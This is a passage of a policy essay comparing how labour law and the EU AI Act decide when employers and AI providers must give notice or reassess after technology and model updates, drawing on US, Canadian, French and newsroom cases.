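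But the two counts cover different periods. Most of the New York notices date from 2025, when Challenger's figure for AI was less than half as high. Companies may also exaggerate AI's role in public because investors tend to like it. When the New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, surveyed local businesses, very few reported layoffs caused by AI. More were retraining staff, and some were hiring fewer people. An employer that stops replacing clerks who leave never files a WARN notice, so the form would miss that effect even if every answer were truthful. A total of zero still looks too low, but it doesn't prove that any particular employer lied.

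The question is also vague. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether employers must answer. Gutstein and Uddin describe the box as mandatory, so specialists seem to disagree about whether it is.

A bill on the New York State Senate website would have employers give more detail by estimating the percentage of positions affected by automation or AI and briefly describing the technology, to the extent that they know. The labour commissioner would publish quarterly summaries. An estimate is harder to leave blank than a checkbox and easier to check against a company's own budgets, but it is still a guess, and an employer could deliberately guess low.

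Another New York bill would require reports whether or not a business lays anyone off. Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes annual reports by businesses with more than 50 employees on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Both houses passed the bill in June 2026, and in August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Such reports could include the clerks whom nobody replaced. However, thousands of businesses with nothing to report would have to complete the paperwork, and employees would learn of a change up to a year late.

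California has kept closer to New York's original approach. Its SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the bill leaves the existing thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. An employer whose layoffs are too small to require notice therefore does not have to disclose AI's role either. Employers could also use the word "caused" to make the same argument that succeeded for Reichhold.

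### Notice after the decision

An employer can meet every threshold and give notice on time, yet still leave its employees with nothing to discuss. Signal Industries decided to close its sign factory in Regina, Saskatchewan, and supply customers there from a more efficient plant in Edmonton. It told the union more than 100 days before the closure. The union asked to negotiate a workplace adjustment plan, but the talks failed.

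*Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board*, by Libby and Klinger, summarises the ruling that followed in 2019. The province's law now covers organisational as well as technological change, and the board held that moving work to another plant could count as such a change. Signal would have owed no notice if it had given up its Regina customers altogether.

The union argued that notice given after the decision was too late, and that bargaining over an adjustment plan included a duty to reconsider the closure. The board disagreed, reasoning that the statute allowed a plan to include alternatives to the change but did not require it to, and that an employer could bargain in good faith without conceding that the plant might stay open.

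Signal lost on a much smaller point. Once a union asks to bargain, the employer must wait until they agree on a plan, somebody notifies the labour minister that the talks have failed, or 90 days have passed. Signal closed the plant after 86 days without notifying the minister, which was an unfair labour practice. It could have closed lawfully on the same day by sending the minister a letter. The company had kept to the date it first announced, so this looks more like an oversight than a plan to evade the law. The lawful part of Signal's conduct affected the employees far more than the closure coming four days early.

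Sweden dealt with this in its 1976 Act on the Joint Regulation of Working Life. According to the Economic Council, employers had to start negotiations before deciding on new technology and postpone the final decision until the negotiations ended. Employees could then influence the choice and not just its consequences.

Early notice has drawbacks for both sides. The employer reveals plans it may never carry out, competitors may hear of them, and good employees may leave a plant that would have stayed open. Enforcement is also difficult, because a board can check the date of a closure but cannot easily tell when managers decided on it. A company can hold talks that seem sincere about a matter it has already settled. A drafter could tie the notice requirement to a visible event, such as a signed supplier contract or a directors' resolution, but managers might then settle everything informally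 beforehand.

### Pilots in French courts

French employers have to consult their works council, a body of elected staff representatives, before certain changes at work. In January 2024, one company presented its council with a plan for new AI applications, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The applications were in use before the council had given its opinion, and the council went to court. According to the legal journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the employer argued that it did not have to consult the council yet because it was only experimenting with the tools and had not implemented them.

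On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, rejected that defence. Some of the tools had been in use for several months, and the judge considered this a first implementation, no longer an experiment before a finished project was presented. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended. Ogletree Deakins reports that the company also had to pay a fine.

The company had told the council about the project more than a year before the ruling. It may have believed in good faith that a pilot was exempt, but the judge did not have to settle that, because the length of use was enough to decide the case. It makes sense to consider length of use, because after several months employees have changed how they work and an employer is unlikely to abandon the tool, whatever the council thinks.

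In July 2025, a court in Créteil also suspended the use of generative AI applications that a press group wanted to introduce, as CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reports. According to CMS's *L’IA suspendue*, the judge was the first to rely expressly on the introduction of new technology itself. On that reasoning, a council would not have to show how much the tool would change anyone's work.

A Paris court reached the opposite conclusion on 10 February 2026, when it held that introducing Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, was not an important enough project to require consultation. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* interprets the case as supporting an exemption for real trials, in which an employer uses a technology for a limited time and has not yet decided to deploy it. It accepts that a council could demand consultation if a trial went on until the outcome was already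 settled. The rulings can be reconciled on that basis, but employers still can't tell exactly when a trial stops qualifying for the exemption.

Legislators could set the day by which employers must consult. A rule might exempt a trial that has an end date, involves a limited number of employees and does not affect their pay or appraisal, but require consultation before any extension. Employers would gain certainty, though some would run one short trial after another, so the rule would also have to count trials of similar tools together. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* warns that earlier consultation can delay a rollout by one or two months if the council calls in an expert. Consultation before a trial can also be too early to be useful, because nobody yet knows much about how the tool will affect the work.

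AI providers use the word "preview" much as the Nanterre employer used "pilot", and some developers excused Google's Gemini redirect because it affected a preview. A notice rule could exempt previews for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and then treat them like any other paid model. Some providers would withdraw previews just before the exemption ended, but developers would at least have to notice the change.

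## The US test of a material change at work and the Politico award

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a private employer whose staff have a union must bargain over pay, hours and other working conditions before changing them. The duty applies only to a change that is "material, substantial and significant", a test applied by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act. This test starts with the effect on people's work, whereas Canada's federal definition starts with the equipment. An American union therefore doesn't have to show that a change was technological, and a change in software can count as easily as a new machine.

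The duty to bargain requires an employer to tell the union about a change early enough for real talks, but the employer can usually go ahead if the talks reach a deadlock. The test has to filter out trivial complaints. In one case that reached the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, the disputed changes ranged from higher health insurance contributions to numbered parking spaces.

### A new tool for an old rule

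In Rust Craft Broadcasting (1976), the company replaced handwritten time records with time clocks without bargaining. The Board found no violation because employees had always had to record their hours, and the clocks only enforced that rule more dependably.

NLRB lawyers reasoned similarly in 2015 about a company that had put a GPS tracker on an employee's truck. The union contract already prohibited "stealing time", according to Inside Privacy's *NLRB says employer can use GPS device to track employees*, and the company had long hired a private investigator to follow suspects, without objection from the union. The investigator could have learned everything the tracker showed by driving behind the truck, and he apparently relied on it only once, after losing sight of the vehicle. The lawyers called the tracker "a mechanical method to assist in the enforcement of an established policy", in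 a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Employer had no duty to bargain over use of GPS tracking device*.

That memo came from the office that decides which cases to prosecute, so it is weaker authority than a Board ruling. Employer Law Report's *Wait…. What?* (2015) notes that the memo also depended on the lack of evidence that the company had disciplined the employee based on GPS data alone. The article describes the facts as unusual and advises employers not to start tracking vehicles without bargaining.

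The employer lost in the NLRB's *Warren Unilube, Inc. and Teamsters, Local Union No. 667* (2012). Warren Unilube packaged motor oil in West Memphis, Arkansas. Eleven days after its employees voted for a union, the company banned most radios and limited mobile phone use to breaks and lunch. Until then, employees outside production only had to stay off their phones while operating equipment. Annie Morris, a forklift driver, used to park and call her children. Her supervisor once saw her on the phone and waited for her to finish. After the change, she made calls out of sight and risked discipline.

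The company pointed out that its handbook had limited personal calls to breaks since 2003. The Board instead compared the new policy with what supervisors had allowed, and found a material change. It also relied on a 2005 decision that an employer must bargain before moving from lax to strict enforcement of an existing rule. One member, Brian Hayes, agreed with the result because the company had threatened discipline, but doubted that stricter enforcement was always a material change. This ruling is weak precedent because the Supreme Court held in 2014 that President Obama had not validly appointed the other two members. The 2005 decision is safer authority because a federal appeals court enforced it.

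Rust Craft and Warren Unilube are in some tension. A time clock is stricter than a handwritten sheet, because an employee who arrives at 9.05 can no longer write 9.00. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two cases is to ask what employees could openly do just before the change. Nobody at Rust Craft was entitled to write down the wrong time, whereas Morris's supervisor had let her make calls. Actual practice is also a useful baseline for AI updates, which can change how a rule works without changing its wording.

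Suppose a call centre uses software to flag calls in which an agent may have been rude, and a supervisor reviews every flagged call. The software flags 4% of calls. After the vendor updates the model, it flags 12%, so an agent who takes 50 calls a day has six reviewed instead of two. The employer would argue that it has always prohibited rudeness and that the new model, like the time clock, only detects it better. The union would answer that agents now face three times as much scrutiny for conduct that the company used to let pass. Under the reasoning in Warren Unilube, the union seems to have the better case, particularly if flagged calls lead to warnings. The union would probably lose if the update only made the transcripts more accurate and supervisors reviewed as many calls as before. The Board does not appear to have ruled on a model update, so this analysis extrapolates from cases about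 clocks and phones.

Warren Unilube also argued that safety law required the new policy. The Board rejected this because a general duty to keep a workplace safe did not dictate these particular rules. Under Hayes, an employer that had to act at once would have been excused, but the company had tolerated the old practice for years. The same distinction would suit AI providers. An urgent patch for a security hole might justify acting first, but a general claim that an update makes a model safer would not.

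### The federal dispute over trivial and substantial changes

Federal agencies come under a separate 1978 statute, which the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) administers. From the mid-1980s, the FLRA required agencies to bargain over any change that had more than a *de minimis*, or trivial, effect on working conditions. In 2019 the Departments of Education and Agriculture asked the FLRA to require a "substantial" change instead. According to the FLRA's *United States Department of Education and United States Department of Agriculture*, they complained that arbitrators, judges and the FLRA itself had applied the old standard inconsistently. In September 2020 the FLRA adopted their proposal in a four-page policy statement, over one member's dissent and without asking for public comment.

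The choice of standard matters for changes that are more than trivial but less than substantial. If an update to a benefits system adds ten minutes of checking to a clerk's day, the union could probably demand talks under the de minimis standard but not under the substantial-impact standard. Many AI updates would have effects of about this size.

Three unions challenged the policy, and in February 2022 a federal appeals court set it aside as inadequately reasoned. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson (2022), in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Federal Labor Relations Authority*, found problems with both the FLRA's criticisms of the old standard and its reasons for adopting the new one.

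The FLRA had complained that the de minimis standard led to bargaining over every decision, however small, and also that its results were unpredictable. Jackson could not see how both could be true. The FLRA cited four pairs of supposedly inconsistent rulings, but the ones she examined differed on their facts, which in her view explained the different results. In one ruling, the FLRA had required bargaining after an agency permanently moved four employees, a quarter of the unit, and one of them lost access to a window. In the paired ruling, an agency had temporarily moved one employee after her own union suggested it, and the FLRA had found the effect trivial.

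The FLRA also claimed that it had never explained why it adopted the de minimis standard in the 1980s. Jackson found explanations in the agency's old decisions and added that an earlier failure to explain would not excuse failing to explain its new decision. Her court had upheld the standard in 2005.

The FLRA asserted that the new standard would be clearer but never compared it with the old one. Jackson saw no obvious reason why unions and employers would disagree less often about "substantial" than about "more than de minimis". The FLRA also wanted to match the NLRB's test for private employers. In 1986 it had reached the opposite conclusion because the sectors differ. Other laws already remove subjects such as pay from most federal bargaining, so it had decided not to narrow the duty to bargain further without good reason. The FLRA could change its position, but it had to acknowledge and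 answer its earlier reasoning.

Jackson's point about clarity applies to any notice rule. Raising the threshold from trivial to substantial exempts more changes, but it still leaves borderline cases, which will involve larger changes. A drafter may have good reasons to prefer a high threshold, such as avoiding cost or delay, but it won't make the rule clearer unless the rule also defines "substantial" more precisely.

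The court did not decide whether the statute would allow a substantial-impact standard, so the FLRA could adopt one again with better reasons. Four years later, the FLRA had not settled the question. In June 2026, its *Social Security Administration, Baltimore, Maryland and American Federation of Government Employees* (2026) applied the de minimis standard to a rule about Skype but did not commit the FLRA to using that standard in future cases.

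In that case, a supervisor's memo had told staff to keep an accurate Skype status in the office as well as at home. Employees had done so for years without a written rule, and the program updated their status automatically. One employee, a union steward, was suspended after setting hers to "do not disturb" and ignoring calls and emails. The majority held that the memo had only made an existing expectation explicit. It compared the memo to a new call-routing system in an earlier case. The FLRA had found that system's effect trivial because staff spent no more time on general enquiries and could still bypass calls to do other work. The dissenting member, Anne Wagner, thought the memo's effect was more than trivial. According to the union, over 40,000 employees were subject to the policy, and Wagner considered it material that the steward's discipline rested partly on the newly explicit rule.

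The call-routing case is the closest of these to an AI update. An update that sent calls to different agents without changing their workload would probably not require bargaining. If it sent the hardest calls to the same few agents, they would have a much stronger claim that bargaining was required.

Since 1986 the FLRA has also ignored the size of the bargaining unit and used the number of affected employees mainly to extend the duty to bargain to more changes. A small effect on hundreds of people may therefore require bargaining even if the same effect on one person would not. The clerks at Manitoba Pool Elevators, who lost because they were only a small part of the workforce, would have fared better under this approach. The FLRA counts effects an agency could reasonably foresee as well as those that have already happened.

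### Politico's contract and its two AI tools

A union can negotiate for more than the law gives it. In 2024 the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at the news company Politico and its energy publication, E&E News, ratified its first contract. The contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before Politico introduces new AI tools that "substantively materially impact job duties" or could lead to layoffs, according to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a release by the guild's parent union, NewsGuild. The contract also requires any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

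Ariel Wittenberg, the guild's chair, described the notice clause slightly differently. *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight* (Roush, 2025) quotes her as saying that it covers "any use of new technology" that will "materially and substantively impact" job duties. The impact wording resembles the NLRB's test, but the fixed 60-day period is considerably better for the union than the general duty to bargain.

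Politico used AI to publish live summaries of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and later of the vice-presidential debate. The summaries appeared near the top of its home page without human editing. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook prohibits, and the summaries also misattributed political actions. Politico removed these errors without issuing corrections, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025).

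The second tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's service for policy professionals, could use it to generate reports of about 500 words that cited journalists' articles. No editor reviewed the reports. The union found one that treated Roe v. Wade as current law, though the Supreme Court overturned the abortion ruling in 2022. Others invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

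### The arguments and the award

The guild argued that Politico had launched both tools without notice or bargaining, and that unedited AI text broke the company's editorial standards. Politico argued that the tools fell outside the journalists' contract because its technology and business staff had developed them. This account of Politico's argument comes from *AI in Court*, an article by the Boston branch of the Democratic Socialists of America (Boston DSA) that sides with the union. The management statement reproduced by Ponsford (2025) in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* gave no fuller defence. In it, Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief wrote that they respected the decision but that the company "must adapt quickly".

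An arbitrator heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for the guild on 26 November. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), NewsGuild's parent union, reports that Politico had broken both provisions by giving no notice and by using new technology without human oversight. The arbitrator considered AI the better choice if only speed mattered, but found that "as used in these instances" it could not match people's accuracy and reliability.

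The arbitrator presumably rejected Politico's argument about its business side, because that argument is hard to reconcile with the ruling for the guild on the Report-Builder. If a notice duty depended on which department had built an AI system, most companies, in journalism or elsewhere, could easily avoid it by describing the system as a product for customers instead of a tool for staff.

It is less clear how the two tools met the clause's threshold for impact. The union's statements do not identify any journalist who lost work or had to do a job differently because of them. The arbitrator may have reasoned that summarising events and writing policy reports are journalists' duties even when an AI tool performs them. Amos Laor, a lawyer for the union, gave a different explanation after the award. He said journalists depend on their reputation and their readers' trust, so AI errors published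 under the same name affect their work. By that reasoning, an update that made an existing tool less accurate could also have a material impact, even if it left everybody's tasks unchanged. Most of what is public about the award comes from the winning side, which has an interest in presenting it as broad.

After months of negotiation, Politico agreed in about May 2026 to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The result is a clear victory for the guild, but because it was negotiated, it doesn't establish that an arbitrator would order an employer to withdraw a tool because it hadn't given notice. The agreement also came more than a year after Politico launched the Report-Builder. A 60-day notice would have brought the two sides together before any subscriber had used the tool.

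### Whether a new model version needs fresh notice

Politico had introduced two new tools without notifying the union of either, so the arbitrator did not need to decide what happens when an employer gives proper notice of a tool and the model inside it later changes.

Suppose Politico had given 60 days' notice of a tool that suggested headlines, and the guild had accepted it. A year later the vendor replaces the model with one that can draft whole articles, and editors start using it for that. If "tool" means the named product, nobody has introduced a new one, but editors are using new technology in a way that plainly affects reporters' duties. The union's descriptions of the clause support different answers on whether the update requires notice. "Introducing new AI tools" suggests a single event, whereas "any use of new technology" could cover each new use, including one that an update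 makes possible.

The guild would have a much weaker claim if editors kept using the tool only for headlines, because a better headline tool resembles the time clock in Rust Craft. An arbitrator might still find a material impact if Politico cut its editing staff because the new model's output needed much less checking, since the clause also covers tools that could lead to layoffs. The decision would then depend on the update's effect and hardly at all on its technical size.

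A later arbitrator would not have to follow the Politico award, especially under a contract with different wording. For updates, the human oversight provision may be more useful than the notice clause, because it applies to the AI output it covers whichever model version produced it. If an update made a tool less accurate and nobody checked the results, the guild could complain without proving that the update was a material change. But the guild would have to wait for the failure, whereas notice is meant to come beforehand.

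A 60-day notice period would also be hard to apply to many updates. An employer using OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` could not give 60 days' notice of changes that it learned of only when they happened. It could instead use a fixed snapshot and switch when the notice period ended, but the vendor will eventually retire the snapshot. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' warning before retiring a model, so an employer that received the minimum would have to notify its union the same day. Employers that agree to a 60-day clause need either longer notice from their vendors or a clause that requires only prompt notice of updates the employer did not choose.

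### Newsroom contracts and disputes in 2025 and 2026

No American newsroom contract reported in these two years appears to state whether a model update requires notice. The disputes have mostly been about whether and how a company may use AI. In 2026, for instance, the union at the Associated Press alleged that the company had ignored its request to bargain over AI, according to Poynter, a journalism institute.

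The dispute at the newspaper company McClatchy comes closest to the question. Its "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's Claude, repackages reporters' articles for particular audiences. Unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star filed grievances under clauses that require advance notice of any "major technological change", according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. Executives have described the tool as "Grammarly on steroids", referring to the spelling and grammar checker. If an arbitrator accepted that description, McClatchy could argue that it had only given staff a stronger version of a familiar aid. The unions have a good answer, which is that correcting a reporter's sentences is a different task from producing a new article out of them. The word "major" may be a bigger obstacle for them, because it could lead an arbitrator to set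 a high threshold and doesn't refer to job duties.

Companies that resist AI clauses often cite the speed of change. In *Fighting the Machine* (2026), Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up", and that this made it hard to commit to anything in a multi-year contract. The New York Times already prohibits newsroom use of generative AI without human guidance and review, but it was reluctant to put that rule in a contract because it too wanted flexibility.

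Evans has a point about rules that name a particular tool or ban a particular use, which may look outdated within a year. The argument is much weaker against a duty to give notice, since a company can promise to tell its staff about changes without predicting them. If anything, that promise is more valuable when tools change fast. Company policies are a poor substitute for such a duty. Bryan Clark, who negotiated for the Idaho Statesman's union, thought McClatchy's AI policy "not necessarily terrible" but complained to CJR that the company could change it whenever it liked. McClatchy had also crossed out a proposed contract sentence requiring human direction and editorial review of AI content. A union that relies on a policy may therefore get no notice when the company changes either the model or the rules for using it.

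A union that wanted its contract to cover updates could define a new tool by what the tool does. The first notice would describe the tool's tasks, the human checks on its output and any use in discipline or appraisal, and the employer would have to give notice again if an update changed any of these. A faster model doing the same work would not require notice. Each update would be compared with the original description, so a headline tool could not become an article-writing tool through a series of small updates without notice. This definition would still miss gradual losses of accuracy unless the employer also agreed to test the tool after each update and share the results.

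## European Union law on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires comparing an updated system with a description written in advance. Before releasing a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must assess it against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, and the first assessment is the baseline for deciding whether a change qualifies as one. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under separate rules that treat an update differently depending on who makes it.

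### The test for high-risk systems

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a system fulfils those requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

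A change to any component can count as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, lists fine-tuning, revised system prompts, reconfigured filters and new arrangements for human oversight among the changes that could affect compliance. A change of purpose can also count, even if the software stays the same. Under Canada's equipment test, by contrast, a new way of working with existing machines never counts.

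The word "affect" is harder to apply because it sets no minimum size and no direction. An update that makes a recruitment tool more accurate for older applicants affects accuracy, though it should not be discouraged. Recital 128 of the Act sets an even lower threshold, referring to any change that "may affect" compliance and giving a new operating system as an example. CERRE wants the Commission to focus on new or greater risks and on significant changes in performance. Its series of papers received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a high threshold, but some minimum does seem necessary for providers to fix small faults quickly.

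Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but the Commission's general guide to EU product rules lets a manufacturer reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect. Most providers of systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, also do the assessment themselves. Outside bodies currently assess only the biometric systems on that list, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A recruitment software company therefore decides whether its own update is substantial and, if so, reassesses the system itself. A national regulator can disagree only if it learns of the update.

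### Changes that the provider planned

Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that keep learning after release. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, these systems learn by "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A tool that adjusts its rankings after every hiring decision fits that description, but one that engineers retrain every three months arguably does not. The provider of the retrained tool can still argue that it foresaw the retraining, because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes of any kind.

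The scope of the exception then depends largely on how specific the plan must be. If a statement such as "we will improve the model from time to time" were enough, every update could count as foreseen. CERRE reads the exception more strictly, arguing that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

Suppose a provider plans to retrain its model quarterly and commits to at least 85% accuracy. It also commits to a gap of no more than five percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. A retrained model with 88% accuracy and a four-point gap is within the plan, but one with 90% accuracy and an eight-point gap is not. Limits like these make the exception workable because both the provider and a regulator can check them. American regulators use a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, for medical devices.

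A broad plan takes more work to assess at the start but avoids repeat assessments later, so providers have a reason to foresee as many changes as they can. The public benefits only if providers test the planned changes as seriously as the original system.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the EU AI Act determines when a system no longer legally counts as the same system, but that many updates below that threshold change how much a user should rely on it. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to describe predetermined changes. A hospital can therefore know what kinds of change to expect, but its doctors may not know when one has happened.

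### Applying the test to a recruitment tool

CERRE analyses the case of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. It considers the first change in the table likely to be a substantial modification and the others uncertain. The remaining judgements are based on the wording of Article 3(23).

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also ranks existing staff for promotion, adds attendance and performance data, and analyses videos | Likely, because the purpose, data and functions all change |
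| It uses the tool for every job it advertises | Probably, if the provider assessed the tool only for entry-level jobs |
| It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | Probably not, if the provider planned this and the results stay within set limits |
| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the provider's settings | Probably not within the range the provider assessed, but possibly outside it |
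| The provider replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly | Likely, unless the initial assessment covered such a replacement |

The model replacement is the closest to the silent updates in earlier cases. Article 3(23) covers a change to the system without specifying who makes it, so the test should still apply to the recruitment company when its model supplier made the change. But if the company calls the model through an alias, and the supplier points that alias to a different model without warning, the company may not know that it needs a new assessment.

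Testing each system separately can also miss a change. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to detect deterioration afterwards. The second raises an alarm sooner for patients whom the first rated high-risk. If a planned update to the first system reduces the share of patients rated high-risk from 20% to 12%, the second will raise alarms later for 8% of patients, although nobody has changed it. Neither provider has clearly made a substantial modification.

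A series of small updates poses a similar problem because the definition applies to one change at a time, although fixing the baseline at the initial assessment should help. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether several minor updates together amount to a substantial modification. It also warns about the extra compliance work, but a yearly comparison with the assessed version would probably take much less effort than reassessing every update.

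How the Act applies to live trials is also uncertain. It exempts research and testing before release but not, in general, testing under real-world conditions. A provider that sends some users' requests to an updated version to compare the results could call this research, but a regulator could consider it a release of the modified system. French employers have made an argument much like the provider's about pilots. The Act provides a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a plan, oversight and informed consent, but has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

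### Who becomes the provider after a modification

The provider carries most of the Act's duties, but Article 25 can transfer them to someone else. A company that substantially modifies another firm's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version if that version is still high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. The retailer that used its recruitment tool for promotions would therefore have to assess a system it did not build.

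A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for filtering CVs also becomes a provider, even if it only writes a prompt template. The position is less clear when staff in a personnel department use an ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs and then compare candidates themselves. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. AI agents add a further difficulty, because an agent with access to a company's systems might sort applicants as part of a wider task without anyone choosing that purpose.

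The original provider must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The modifier appears to have no direct duty to tell the original provider about the change. The Act also does not specify how a supplier should notify the companies that build on its product. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and a careful provider would use that agreement to demand advance notice of model updates. Small companies may have trouble getting a large AI developer to agree to this.

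### Dates, older systems and missing guidance

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them through an amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

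If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system by the relevant date, it can keep selling new units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This grace period gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline and then avoid major updates, including some that would make the systems safer.

Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of which changes its provider foresaw. A regulator will then need another baseline, perhaps the system's design and documentation on the date the rules took effect, and providers would be wise to preserve both.

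The Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE still described as forthcoming in June 2026. The draft guidelines it published in May deal with which systems are high-risk, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Without the other standards, it is hard to tell whether an update affects compliance.

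The Commission could borrow from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that has a very similar definition of substantial modification. Under draft guidance on that law, the relevant questions were whether a software update opens a new route of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The draft also gave worked examples of updates that would and would not qualify. The Commission has since issued guidance to manufacturers, in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The same method could work for AI, though accuracy and bias would need their own examples.

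### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission set a threshold for the computing power used in the modification, as an indicator of such a change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold at more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

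Outsiders often don't know how much computing power a developer used, so the guidelines provide fallback figures for a modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the amount. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as one-third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for those with systemic risk.

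Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A modifier that knows this figure becomes a provider above 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training effort is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are those in the training text. If the model has 300 billion parameters and a company fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, the calculation is:

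6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰

That is about 1/56,000 of the threshold, which the company would need some 5.6 trillion tokens to reach. The fallback figure is lower because it assumes a smaller original model, but the fine-tune would still be less than 1/18,000 of it. Yet a company could use those 100 million tokens to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The threshold has a sensible purpose, because thousands of companies fine-tune models and few of them could take on a developer's duties. Computing power is also fairly easy to measure before the work starts. The rule leaves the duties for high-risk systems in place, so a company that fine-tunes a model into a recruitment tool can still become the provider of that tool. But computing power is a very poor indicator of changed behaviour, as the GPT-4o update showed. The one-third rule is best understood as a way of deciding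 who is responsible for a model, and it would work badly as a test of whether the model should be evaluated again.

### Later changes by the original provider

The one-third rule does not apply to a developer that updates its own model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines instead treat all of the developer's work on a model as part of one lifecycle. In the Commission's view, this lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, and includes everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release.

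A model's name therefore has very little bearing on whether it legally counts as new. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model and gives it a new version number, it is still legally the same model, and OpenAI's existing duties continue. If OpenAI points `chat-latest` to a model from a fresh pre-training run, that model is legally new even though customers see the same name. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened, because developers seldom disclose when they have trained a new model from scratch.

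This lifecycle approach prevents a developer from escaping its duties by making each update small. The developer must keep its technical documentation current and, for models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle. Later training also counts toward the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If it takes a model past that threshold, the stricter rules apply and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The lifecycle approach has no trigger for individual updates, but the developers' Code of Practice supplies one.

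### What the Code of Practice requires after an update

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it writes a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report goes to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.

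The developer must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. A serious incident or a material change in how people use the model can also count. This test covers much of the system around the weights and depends on risk, so it is a much better trigger than computing power.

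The deadline depends on whether the developer made the change deliberately. If so, the developer must finish both the risk assessment and the revised report before release. Otherwise, it must act within a reasonable time after learning of the grounds for revision. It must give the AI Office the revised report within five business days of completing it. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

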